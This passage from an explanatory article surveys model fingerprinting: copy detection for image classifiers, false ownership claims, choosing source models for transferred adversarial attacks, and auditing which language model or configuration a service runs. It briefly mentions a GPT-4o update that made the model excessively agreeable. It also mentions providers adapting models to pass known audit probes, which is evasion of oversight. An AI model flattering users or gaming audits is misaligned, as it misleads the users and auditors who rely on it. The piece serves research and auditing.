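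The same small team also wrote both papers and did not test FBI or SAC in either. Geng and colleagues may not have run AKH as its designers intended. They describe it as making adversarial examples out of misclassified images, while Godinot and colleagues send the misclassified images unaltered.

Fingerprints that rely on a model's mistakes do seem vulnerable to some adversarial training. In Geng and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests, when the thief trained the known model further on adversarial examples, AKH's AUC was 0.531 on CIFAR-10 and 0.221 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.929 and 0.758 for IrisFP. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, AKH did better than IrisFP, with 0.837 against 0.704. AKH caught 92% of adversarially trained copies in the AAAI benchmark, but those copies had learned from the known model's labels, including its mistakes. A thief who trains on correct labels may instead remove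 the mistakes the owner is looking for. FBI could have the same problem, since it also depends on the known model's mistakes.

Crafted probes don't work well in the hardest cases either. On CIFAR-100, AnaFP had an AUC of 0.596 for distilled copies and AKH had 0.592, both not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. When the thief pruned the model before distilling it, AKH did slightly better than AnaFP, with an AUC of 0.601 compared to 0.574.

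The case for crafting adversarial probes is strongest when the known model makes very few mistakes, because FBI and AKH then run short of misclassified pictures. An adversarial search can still produce probes, as AnaFP does by starting from pictures that the model classifies correctly with complete confidence.

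## When do unrelated models look like copies?

FBI flags a suspect model whose successes and mistakes follow the known model's too closely, and AKH flags one that repeats the known model's wrong labels. Either result is evidence of copying only if separately trained models rarely produce it. FBI assumes that such models answer independently, which is only roughly true, partly because the same pictures are easy or hard for different models.

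### Easy and hard pictures

Suppose two unrelated models each get 90 of 100 easy pictures right and 20 of 100 hard ones, and their successes are independent within each group. On average, both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81 easy pictures and 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 4 hard ones. The last column shows the number we would expect if their successes were independent over all 200 pictures.

| | Easy | Hard | All | All, if independent |
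|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 4 | 85 | 60.5 |
| Only the known model right | 9 | 16 | 25 | 49.5 |
| Only the suspect right | 9 | 16 | 25 | 49.5 |
| Both wrong | 1 | 64 | 65 | 40.5 |

Within either group, FBI's distance between the models is 1. Over all 200 pictures, they agree 75% of the time instead of the 50.5% expected of independent models, and the distance falls to 0.90. Independent models would fall below 0.99 only about 5% of the time, so a tester who set the threshold there would flag nearly every unrelated model of this kind as a copy.

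In general, let a and b be the two models' chances of being right on a given picture. If nothing but the picture links their answers, then

P(both right) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b),

where the covariance measures how far a and b rise and fall together from picture to picture. In the example it is 0.35² = 0.1225, which accounts for the 24.5 extra shared successes. It disappears if every picture is equally hard.

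Maho and colleagues checked their assumption on all 583,740 pairs of their 1,081 models. The distance between models from different families rarely reached 1 on randomly chosen images, but it moved closer to 1 on the images that models disagree on most. Dropping the easy images probably narrows the range of difficulty, which would increase the distances.

The pattern was known before FBI appeared. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to much newer designs. For each of the 2,145 pairs, it measured how often both models were right or both were wrong. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected for models with the same accuracies if their errors were independent.

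### Correcting for chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, using a score they call error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The averages from Mania and colleagues give a κ of about (0.85 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.6.

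The models in the table have a κ of (0.75 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.49, although only the difficulty of the pictures links them. The correction therefore removes agreement due to accuracy but not agreement due to shared difficulty.

Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen ImageNet networks on several kinds of picture. The highest κ between any two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on line drawings, even though these networks have different designs and one has 121 layers while the other has 18. Pairs of networks from the same design family had a higher κ on average, but all the networks were highly consistent with one another.

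A real copy can score lower than that. Suppose a thief's modifications lower a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 68%, the limit Maho and colleagues allow. Even if the copy gets nothing right that the original got wrong, the two are both right or both wrong on only 88% of pictures, and κ is at most 0.69. The two scores come from different pictures, so they can't be compared directly, but the example rules out a universal cut-off for κ. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for concluding that two systems work the same way.

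Recent work on images mostly finds that different models tend to make the same errors. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the errors of two neural networks on CIFAR-10 were strongly correlated. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports that every model in the study misclassified the same 823 skin images. If errors had fallen on images at random, there would have been between zero and about three such images. Ambiguous images, shared training data or similar designs could explain the overlap.

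Unrelated models don't always share errors, though. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) uses two large models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, because their errors are uncorrelated. It finds wrong labels in ImageNet and in datasets derived from it by examining pictures on which the two models agree. The estimated error rates in the derived datasets were 1.7 to 5.8 times as high as in ImageNet.

Wrong labels can make unrelated models look like copies when a method looks for shared mistakes. Suppose the owner's model disagrees with the labels on 200 pictures, but on 40 of them the model is right and the label is wrong. Most accurate models will give the same answer on those 40, and the tester will count each one as a shared mistake. An owner should therefore check the labels of any pictures chosen because the model seemed to get them wrong.

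### Shared mistakes in language models

The largest recent studies of shared mistakes are about text. Their figures don't apply to image classifiers, but their methods and some of the causes they found probably do.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own score, CAPA, has the same form as κ but counts agreement only when two models choose the same option. It can also use the probabilities that the models give to each option. For questions with n options, the expected agreement becomes

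pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (n − 1),

because two models that are wrong independently, with no preference among the wrong options, will pick the same one 1 time in n − 1.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each. Each model is right on 60, and they are both right on 50 and both wrong on 30. Error consistency is 0.58 whichever wrong answers they choose. CAPA is 0.49 if they choose the same wrong option on 20 of the 30 questions, and 0.15 if they never do. CAPA assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one wrong option is especially misleading, unrelated models will choose it together, and CAPA will count that as similarity.

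Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so that models trained on another developer's output wouldn't distort the result. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the second leaderboard, having the same developer raised the rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same base architecture raised it by 7.6. Pairs of more accurate models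 also chose the same wrong option more often, even when their developers and architectures differed.

A fingerprint threshold that worked on older, weaker models may flag too many unrelated newer ones as copies. This is an inference from results on text models, and nobody seems to have tested it on image fingerprints.

### Alike for honest reasons

Companies often train on the same public pictures, which can lead some methods to flag independent models as copies. Dataset inference, for example, looks for signs that a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with honestly chosen probes, an independent CIFAR-10 model could score as high as 90% on a normalised version of this test. The lowest-scoring copy scored 72.8%, so any threshold low enough to catch it would also flag that independent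 model.

A shared pretrained base is harder to deal with because the similarity does come from a common origin. Suppose two companies download the same public network and each fine-tunes it to recognise car parts. Neither has copied the other, but if one fingerprints its model and tests the other's, it may well get a match, because both models keep many of the base network's boundaries. That company can check for this by running the probes on the public base and on other models built from it. If those models also match on a probe, that match is not evidence that anyone stole the company's own work.

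Distillation from a common teacher can also make unrelated models look like copies. If two companies train their own networks on a third model's answers, both networks learn some of its mistakes. Suppose the teacher gets 200 pictures wrong and each student repeats 70% of its wrong labels, independently of the other. The students will then share about 98 of those wrong labels, even though neither company has seen the other's model.

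Outsiders usually can't tell these causes apart. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers know of no publicly stated direct link between the two models. Two Meta models with a known link agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The difficulty of the questions is very unlikely to produce a figure like 99.87%, but a licence or a common supplier could.

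### False accusations on purpose

A dishonest owner can also deliberately choose probes that unrelated models will match. The owner drops or reverses the requirement that probes be unique to the model and its copies, and crafts adversarial examples that transfer to as many models as possible.

Liu and colleagues tested false claims of copying against six published schemes, four for watermarks and two for fingerprints, on CIFAR-10, ten classes of ImageNet and Amazon's commercial face-analysis service. They assumed that the accuser had registered the probes before the suspect model existed and knew only what kind of data it would be trained on. The claims succeeded against every scheme when the judge set the threshold midway between the results for copies and those for independent models.

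The threshold for calling a model a copy depends on which models the judge uses to set it. For conferrable examples on CIFAR-10, the highest matching rate of an independent model gives a threshold of 28%, and the lowest matching rate of an extracted copy gives 87%. The lower threshold makes false claims easy, while the higher one lets a thief escape by changing the model a little more. Neither threshold stopped the false probes, which matched 94% of the time on an independent model with a different design and different training pictures, 98% when the designs were the same, and 99% when the training pictures were the same.

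An accuser doesn't need a good model to make a false claim. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 75% accuracy was enough to claim that an unrelated one with 86% accuracy was a copy, though a judge might reasonably ask how a thief could have turned the weaker model into the stronger one.

Methods that compare patterns of answers instead of wrong labels are open to the opposite trick. Shao and colleagues altered pictures to make them unusually easy, so that any competent model would answer correctly and with great confidence. These are the average distances to the accuser's model for dog-breed classifiers:

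| Method | Independent models, normal probes | Independent models, easy probes | Real copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDiff | 0.131 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| Zest | 0.177 | 0.114 | 0.095 |
| SAC | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.079 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that all three methods are vulnerable, but the table clearly supports this only for ModelDiff. With Zest, the independent models stayed farther away than the average copy. SAC could hardly separate the two groups even before the attack.

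### FIT-Print's targeted signature

Shao and colleagues blame false matches on the freedom that accusers have. If any set of matching answers counts as a fingerprint, an accuser can choose from a huge number of sets. Their method, FIT-Print, requires the answers to encode a pattern fixed in advance. The default pattern is a 16 × 16 picture of a file and a pen, represented as 256 bits that are each 1 or −1. The owner registers the model, the probes and the pattern with a trusted third party.

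FIT-ModelDiff, the first of two methods for turning a model's answers into bits, uses a pair of pictures for each bit, an original and a slightly altered version. The bit is 1 if the cosine similarity of the model's two outputs is at least cos(π/8), about 0.924, and −1 otherwise. It therefore records whether the alteration leaves the output nearly unchanged. Reading all 256 bits takes 512 queries.

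The second, FIT-LIME, divides a picture into 256 blocks and blanks out random combinations of them. It records how uncertain the model is each time and fits a linear formula that gives each block a weight. The sign of each weight gives one bit of the fingerprint.

To craft the probes, the owner adjusts the pictures to minimise

Σ max(0, 0.01 − vᵢFᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the bit that the pattern requires and vᵢ is the number whose sign gives the model's bit. A term reaches 0 once vᵢ has the right sign with a margin of 0.01. The search averages this over several modified copies of the known model, so that the pattern survives modification, and adds a penalty for large changes to the pictures.

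The tester reads the suspect's 256 bits and flags the suspect if the share of wrong bits is at most 0.316, which allows up to 80 errors. Shao and colleagues chose this threshold by treating each bit of an unrelated model as a fair coin toss. Under this assumption, an unrelated model would get 128 bits wrong, give or take 8, and the chance of 80 or fewer errors would be below one in a billion.

### Does the one-in-a-billion figure hold?

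The calculation assumes that every bit is independent and equally likely to be right or wrong, but Shao and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't always true. When suspects returned only labels, unrelated models got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average with FIT-ModelDiff and 39.9% with FIT-LIME. Even if the bits were independent, a model with a 36.9% chance of error on each would pass the test about 3% of the time. That is tens of millions of times more often than one in a billion, although none of the unrelated models in the experiment passed.

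The coin-toss assumption also leaves a loophole in FIT-ModelDiff. If the accuser barely alters the pictures, every model's output stays almost the same, and every bit is 1. An accuser who registers a pattern with 70% ones would then find only 30% of the bits wrong on any model, few enough to flag it as a copy. The registrar could close this loophole by drawing the pattern at random.

In the main experiments, the known models were two network designs, each trained once on flowers and once on dog breeds. For each of these four models, there were 12 copies and 36 "independent" models. The table gives the share of models flagged:

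| Method | Fine-tuned or pruned copies | Extracted copies | Copies moved to a new task | Independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIT-ModelDiff and FIT-LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 50% | not applicable | 30.6% |
| MetaV | 100% | 87.5% | not applicable | 4.8% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 50% | 100% | 4.0% |
| Zest | 96% | 25% | not applicable | 7.6% |
| SAC | 100% | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

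FIT-Print also still identified copies when the thief tried to remove the fingerprint. The most effective attempt, in which the thief knew the pattern but not the probes, raised the share of wrong bits from 4.7% to 14.9%. When a dishonest accuser crafted FIT-Print probes on unrelated models so that the probes would transfer to others, the share of wrong bits on other unrelated models hardly changed and stayed above the threshold.

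The perfect score on independent models is weaker evidence than it looks. The 36 independent models for each known model were the copies of the other three. None had the same design as the known model and was trained separately on the same pictures, which would be the hardest kind of independent model to tell from a copy. Two thirds of the comparisons involved a model from the other dataset. The 144 comparisons also come from only 12 pairings of known models, so they are not statistically independent. If they were, zero false alarms would rule out a false positive rate above about 2% with 95% confidence. Zero false alarms in 12 pairings would rule out only rates above 22%.

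Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally proved that the method resists false claims and that the registry it relies on doesn't exist yet. They also don't know whether the method would work on models whose output is partly random, such as diffusion models, which generate pictures from noise.

### What a false positive rate covers

The same problem affects every threshold set on a collection of unrelated models. Suppose the match rates of such models are normally distributed, with a mean of 30% of the owner's probes and a standard deviation of 10 points. A threshold of about 46% then flags 5% of these models. Suppose also that rivals built on the same public base as the owner's model match 45% on average, with the same spread. The test would flag 44% of those rivals. If one in five real rivals were of this kind, the overall false positive rate would be about 13%, even though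 the owner had correctly measured 5% on the original collection.

Maho and colleagues set FBI's threshold on 36,754 negative cases, but these came from 35 original models, which form only 595 pairs. A 5% false positive rate could mean that every pair has a small risk of a false match, or that about 30 pairs match nearly every time and the rest never do. In the first case, a fresh batch of pictures would probably clear a wrongly accused company. In the second, if the company's model belonged to one of the 30 pairs, nearly every new batch would give the same false match.

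An owner should therefore report results separately for the rival models that are hardest to distinguish from copies: those with the same design, those trained on the same public images, and those built on the same base model.

### Registering and checking the probes

An accuser can fake a fingerprint by choosing the probes after querying the suspect. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' study, separately trained ImageNet networks gave the same label on about 55% of the pictures that one of them got wrong. At that rate, an accuser who queried an unrelated suspect on 1,000 such pictures would find about 550 matches and could present any 100 of them as a perfect fingerprint. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues require the owner to register a timestamped cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model and the probes without revealing them. The probes then have to be older than the suspect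 model.

A timestamp doesn't stop an accuser from registering probes that nearly every model will match, so someone else has to test the probes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and reject the claim if the probes also flag those as copies. An accuser who could query the judge's models might craft probes that don't flag them, so the judge would need to limit how often anyone can file a claim.

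The number of independent models tested also matters. If the probes flag none of 20, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 models with no false positives, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Few judges could afford to train that many large networks.

Alternatively, the judge can make the probes if a dispute arises, so the owner only has to register the model itself. This is easiest with ordinary images, because the judge can draw a batch at random from a collection that neither side controls. However, FBI would detect fewer copies without the owner's best batches.

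## What else can a similarity score tell an outsider?

FBI's distance can also help people who aren't trying to prove theft. An attacker with only black-box access to a target classifier can craft an adversarial image on a public source model and hope that it also fools the target. This should work better when the two models are similar, and FBI can measure their similarity with ordinary pictures. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023) tested whether this distance helps an attacker pick a source. Two of the three also designed FBI.

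### Scoring a transferred attack

Researchers usually report the share of transferred images that fool the target. This share can be high even when the source is a poor choice. If the source is hard to fool, the images need large changes to fool it, and a large change fools most weaker models whatever its direction. Maho and colleagues therefore measure how large a change the attacker needs.

In their test, the attacker takes only a direction from the source and moves the original picture along it until the target's label changes. The distortion is the length of this move divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, which is roughly the average change per value. A real attacker would need a few queries to find the point where the label changes, but the experiment assumes the attacker finds it exactly.

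They compare the result with two other attacks on the same target. The white-box attack uses the target's own gradients. The black-box attack uses no source and finds its way with 2,000 queries that return only labels. If W, B and S are the average distortions of the white-box, black-box and transferred attacks, the transferability score is

T = (B − S) / (B − W).

A score of 1 means the transferred attack does as well as the white-box attack, and 0 means it does no better than the black-box attack. Suppose the average distortion is 1 for the white-box attack (W) and 10 for the black-box attack (B). A transferred attack with an average distortion of 5.5 then scores 0.5. One with an average distortion of 11.8 scores −0.2, which means the attacker would have done better without a source.

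### How much does similarity help?

The experiment used 48 ImageNet models, each as both source and target, and 100 pictures that all 48 classify correctly. For each target, Maho and colleagues excluded sources with the same kind of design, leaving about 45 sources. The results therefore apply to separately trained models of different designs, not to copies.

One of the three methods tested for choosing a source is to send 200 ordinary pictures to the target and pick the source with the smallest FBI distance. Using more pictures brought no further gain.

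The second method, image-specific transfer, never queries the target. For each picture, the attacker uses every source model to craft a change, tests it on the other public models, and keeps the source that needs the least distortion to make them misclassify the picture. The chosen source can therefore differ from one picture to the next.

The third combines the two criteria by dividing similarity (1 minus the FBI distance) by average distortion. Suppose source A has a similarity of 0.10 and its change needs an average distortion of 5 on the other models, while source B has a similarity of 0.06 and needs 2. A scores 0.02 and B scores 0.03, so the attacker uses B for that picture.

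The table gives the scores for three attacks designed to transfer between models. DI, the most successful, varies the picture during the search so that the change doesn't fit the source model too closely.

| How the attacker chooses the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| FBI similarity | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Image-specific transfer | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
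| Both | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With DI, choosing by FBI similarity closes half the gap between a random choice and the best one. The similarity score therefore gives some information about shared weaknesses, even between models with no common origin. But image-specific transfer closes about four fifths of the gap without querying the target, and adding the 200 FBI queries raises its score by only 0.02.

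The last row is a hard standard for FBI because it allows a different source for each picture, while FBI similarity picks one source per target. For about 40% of pictures, some other source beats the one that does best overall.

The choice of source also matters less to an attacker who can craft each image on several sources at once. With three random sources, DI scored 0.43, which is better than with one carefully chosen source. Picking the three by FBI similarity raised the score to 0.59, and using both criteria raised it to 0.64.

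### One number for two directions

FBI gives the same similarity whichever of two models comes first, but an attack can transfer in one direction and not the other. Suppose model A labels an image "cat" if either the fur or the outline is cat-like, while model B's answer depends only on the fur. An image that fools A has to change both, so it also fools B, but an image that fools B may change only the fur, and A will still answer "cat". A symmetric score therefore can't correctly predict transfer in both directions.

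*Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations* (2024) reports that the success of attacks transferred from one model to another did not predict the success of attacks transferred in the opposite direction.

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, use transfer to define similarity. They take pictures that both models classify correctly, measure how often each model's adversarial images fool the other, average the two rates and take the logarithm. If A's images fool B 60% of the time and B's fool A 10% of the time, the average is 35%, the same as for two models that fool each other 35% of the time. The score sensibly grouped 69 ImageNet classifiers with similar designs, but the averaging hides how well attacks transfer in a given direction, which is what an attacker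 most needs to know. An outsider also couldn't compute the score, because one of the two rates requires the target's gradients.

### What a defender can do with this

Keeping weights secret protects a classifier less if a similar public model exists. With DI, similarity scores between the related designs MobileNetV2 and RexNet came close to 0.7. A company that lightly fine-tunes a public network is probably even more exposed, though the selection experiment left out source models that similar.

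An operator has little chance of blocking the 200 ordinary photographs, but may notice the later search for the crossing point because it sends several nearly identical pictures in a row.

Defenders can instead run the comparison themselves and attack their own model from the public models that resemble it most. Those models alone aren't enough, because similarity only partly predicts how well attacks transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends using more than two stand-in models, including at least one that is very similar to the defender's model and at least one that is not.

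Later tests with other measures of similarity had mixed results. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared networks by centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two networks' internal activations relate the same pictures to one another. This requires white-box access to both networks. A decision tree given these similarities predicted the success of some kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy, but the results varied between subsets of the data. The similarities for all pairs fell between 0.32 and 0.57, a narrow range that gave little basis for prediction.

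Simpler rules for predicting transfer did worse. *BlackboxBench* (2023) concludes that similar architecture is not a reliable predictor of transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by how well they resist direct attack and found that a source's rank was not a significant factor in how well its images transferred. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that the usual test allows large changes to an image and counts any wrong label as a success, so a high success rate can come from the choice of source alone.

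### Which language model is answering?

An outsider may also want to know which language model runs behind a chatbot, but asking the chatbot is unreliable. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that most models couldn't give their exact version and that many named the wrong one. SOLAR-10.7B, for instance, identified itself as an OpenAI model, probably because its training data included text generated by OpenAI's models.

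Language models are harder to fingerprint than classifiers because their answers are partly random and depend on how the operator has set up the model. The operator usually adds a system prompt (hidden instructions that come before the user's text) and may supply retrieved documents. Good probes therefore have to tell models apart under any setup.

Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate questions, some written by hand and some generated by a language model, and used a step-by-step search to pick eight that work well together. Some questions are about the model itself. "Who created you?" was a good probe even though the answers are often false, because different models give different false answers. Other questions request something harmful, because models word their refusals differently. Others mix several languages in one sentence.

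LLMmap converts each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. A small neural network combines the eight lists and identifies the model as one of 42. For training, the team collected answers from each model under 75 setups that varied the system prompt and sampling settings. The test used system prompts and settings that had not appeared in training.

LLMmap identified the right model 95.3% of the time with all eight questions and about 90% of the time with three. Its accuracy was lowest, about 85%, for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model. That error would be useful to an owner looking for copies, who would want a fine-tuned version to match the original.

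Those figures apply only when the model is one of the 42. A second version of LLMmap stores a signature for each model and finds the closest signature, much as FBI finds the closest family. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% of the time for models added to the database later, without retraining. A separate classifier detects whether a model is missing from the database, with about 82% accuracy.

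### Ordinary prompts and crafted ones

LLMmap also works with everyday requests, such as rewriting a sentence or finding a synonym. Pasquini and colleagues drew three random sets of 30 such prompts from a public collection and retrained the network on the answers. Accuracy reached about 90%, which the crafted prompts achieved with roughly a tenth as many queries.

In return, questions such as requests for synonyms are much harder to block. When the operator replaced answers that named a model or contained a typical refusal, the accuracy of the eight crafted questions fell by more than half. An operator can't replace the answers to requests for synonyms without failing ordinary customers. Crafted prompts are even easier to block if an algorithm optimises them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints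 Adversarially Robust?* that the resulting prompts look like random strings, which an operator can recognise and filter out.

Some services also report how many tokens a prompt contains, and models that split text differently give different counts. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tested this easily obtained clue to whether models are related, using a threshold fixed in advance. The rule had been perfect on the data used to develop it. On new data, it could be applied to only half of the cases, and within those it identified only half of the true matches. Matching counts show that two services prepare text in the same way, but not that they run related models.

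### Comparing distributions instead of answers

Many companies host open models such as Meta's Llama for paying customers. A customer who knows which model the host claims to run may want to check that the host hasn't compressed or altered it. LLMmap is a poor tool for this because its designers trained it to ignore such differences. The customer needs a fragile test, meaning one that detects small changes to the model. But one changed answer doesn't prove tampering, because language models often generate text with some randomness, so an unaltered model can answer the same question differently.

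Suppose we ask two models to name a flower many times:

| Answer | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 50% | 20% |
| Tulip | 30% | 30% |
| Lily | 20% | 50% |

Two answers from P match 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time, and so do two answers from Q. One answer from each matches 29% of the time. Most pairs of answers differ even when they come from the same model, so a single mismatch is almost no evidence that the models differ. The evidence comes from how often each answer occurs. In 100 answers from each model, "rose" will appear about 50 times for P and about 20 times for Q, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

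Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap with the maximum mean discrepancy,

M = (average match within P) + (average match within Q) − 2 × (average match between P and Q).

In the example, M = 0.38 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.29 = 0.18. If the two models had the same distribution, all three averages would be equal and M would be 0.

Exact matching works for one-word answers but not for paragraphs, because two 50-token replies are almost never identical, even from the same model. All three averages would be close to 0 whatever the host had done. Gao and colleagues therefore count the positions at which two replies have the same token. For example, "a red rose" and "a red tulip" match at two of three positions. This measure can miss some differences between distributions, but it needs far fewer replies to detect the common ones.

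Small samples produce some discrepancy by chance. To find out how much, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the reference model and computes M for each pair. If the host's value is larger than 95% of these values, the tester concludes that the host's distribution differs from the reference model's, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

The probes were ordinary requests to continue a passage from Wikipedia. With 25 passages and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It detected 16-bit weights, the mildest compression, much less often. It also detected fine-tuning that consisted of a single pass through 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code, unlike the test passages.

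### Auditing the hosts

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services at nine companies, each claiming to run one of four Llama models. They accepted either full-precision or 16-bit weights as genuine and allowed a 1% risk of a false alarm. Eleven services failed, whereas fewer than one would have failed on average if all 31 had been genuine. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

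The size of M also indicates how far a service has moved from the reference model. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Perplexity's replies were less varied than the reference model's, which a change in the sampling settings could explain. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, so this result doesn't show that Perplexity had substituted another model.

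A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI's services passed every test, although it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind (it disclosed quantization). It may not have quantized the tested models, or the change may have been too small to detect. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication.

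Other tests use the same principle with different access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test using one reply per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the local model's ranking, so ranks that cluster reveal a difference. Unlike the discrepancy M, which needs only text, this test needs the local model's probabilities. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the discrepancy to AI agents by comparing how often they choose each available tool, and exact matching is enough because the list of tools is short.

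### Recognising a configuration

A regulator can know that something has changed without knowing which setup is running. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) try to identify the exact configuration: the weights, their precision, the system prompt and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Erwan Le Merrer, another of FBI's designers, is a co-author.

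The probe is a prompt for a random sequence made up of two words, such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this. In a truly random sequence of 100 words, about 50 of the 99 neighbouring pairs repeat the same word, give or take 5. A model that alternates too often might repeat a word only 35 times. Over 32 sequences, chance variation shrinks to about one percentage point, so even a slight bias is detectable. FLIPS computes 57 statistics of this kind for each sequence, many of them from a standard test suite for random-number generators, then uses a classifier trained on 300 sequences from each configuration.

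On a benchmark of 237 configurations of 25 open models, FLIPS identified the correct configuration 60.1% of the time with 8 queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. A version of LLMmap retrained for the task peaked at 33.4% and stopped improving after about four queries. LLMmap's questions were chosen to give the same result under different system prompts, so its low score here doesn't count against it for its original purpose.

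FLIPS rarely got the underlying model wrong. It mostly confused system prompts or levels of precision within one model. Accuracy also fell at a higher temperature, from 97.7% at 0.4 to 71.5% at 1.0 with no system prompt.

Configurations outside the list remain a problem, as they are for image classifiers. When Richardeau and colleagues withheld a tenth of the configurations from training, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as new, and only 23% of all the samples it flagged were in fact new. Among 1,000 samples, 96 of them from new configurations, it would correctly flag about 40 and wrongly flag about 130. In nine cases out of ten, the new configuration differed from the closest known one in a single setting, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

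### When the name stays the same

A service can keep its name while the system behind it changes. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so a test like LLMmap could have correctly identified the model as GPT-4o each day without detecting the change users had noticed.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that a safety finding is of little use later if nobody can tell which system it was about. They examined a label that OpenAI attaches to some replies to identify the configuration that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names, for 69,600 replies in total.

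Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels. Some names include a date and are supposed to refer to a fixed version, but their labels varied too. Even for the most consistent name, the most common label appeared on only 18.8% of replies, so two replies picked at random would share a label less than a fifth of the time.

This rules out the label as a stable identifier, but it doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed 223 times. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the label covers, and a new label may reflect different hardware or serving software with the same weights. Ristea and Mavroudis didn't compare the models' replies.

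Their result complicates tests that compare distributions. If a service rotates between slightly different configurations, two samples taken a week apart may differ even though nobody has updated the model. To detect real updates, a tester should collect the reference sample over several days and set the threshold by comparing those days with one another.

A dishonest provider could also learn which probes a tester uses and adjust a new version of its model to give the old answers to them. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using one public set of probes, so that others can repeat the check, and a private set that changes. If the answers to the public probes still match but the answers to the private ones don't, the provider may have adapted to the test.

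One proposal for stronger assurance is to run the model inside protected hardware that signs each reply together with a code for the exact configuration. Any change to the configuration would change the code, even if the answers remained similar. But the provider has to build and operate such a system, while an outsider can already send probes.
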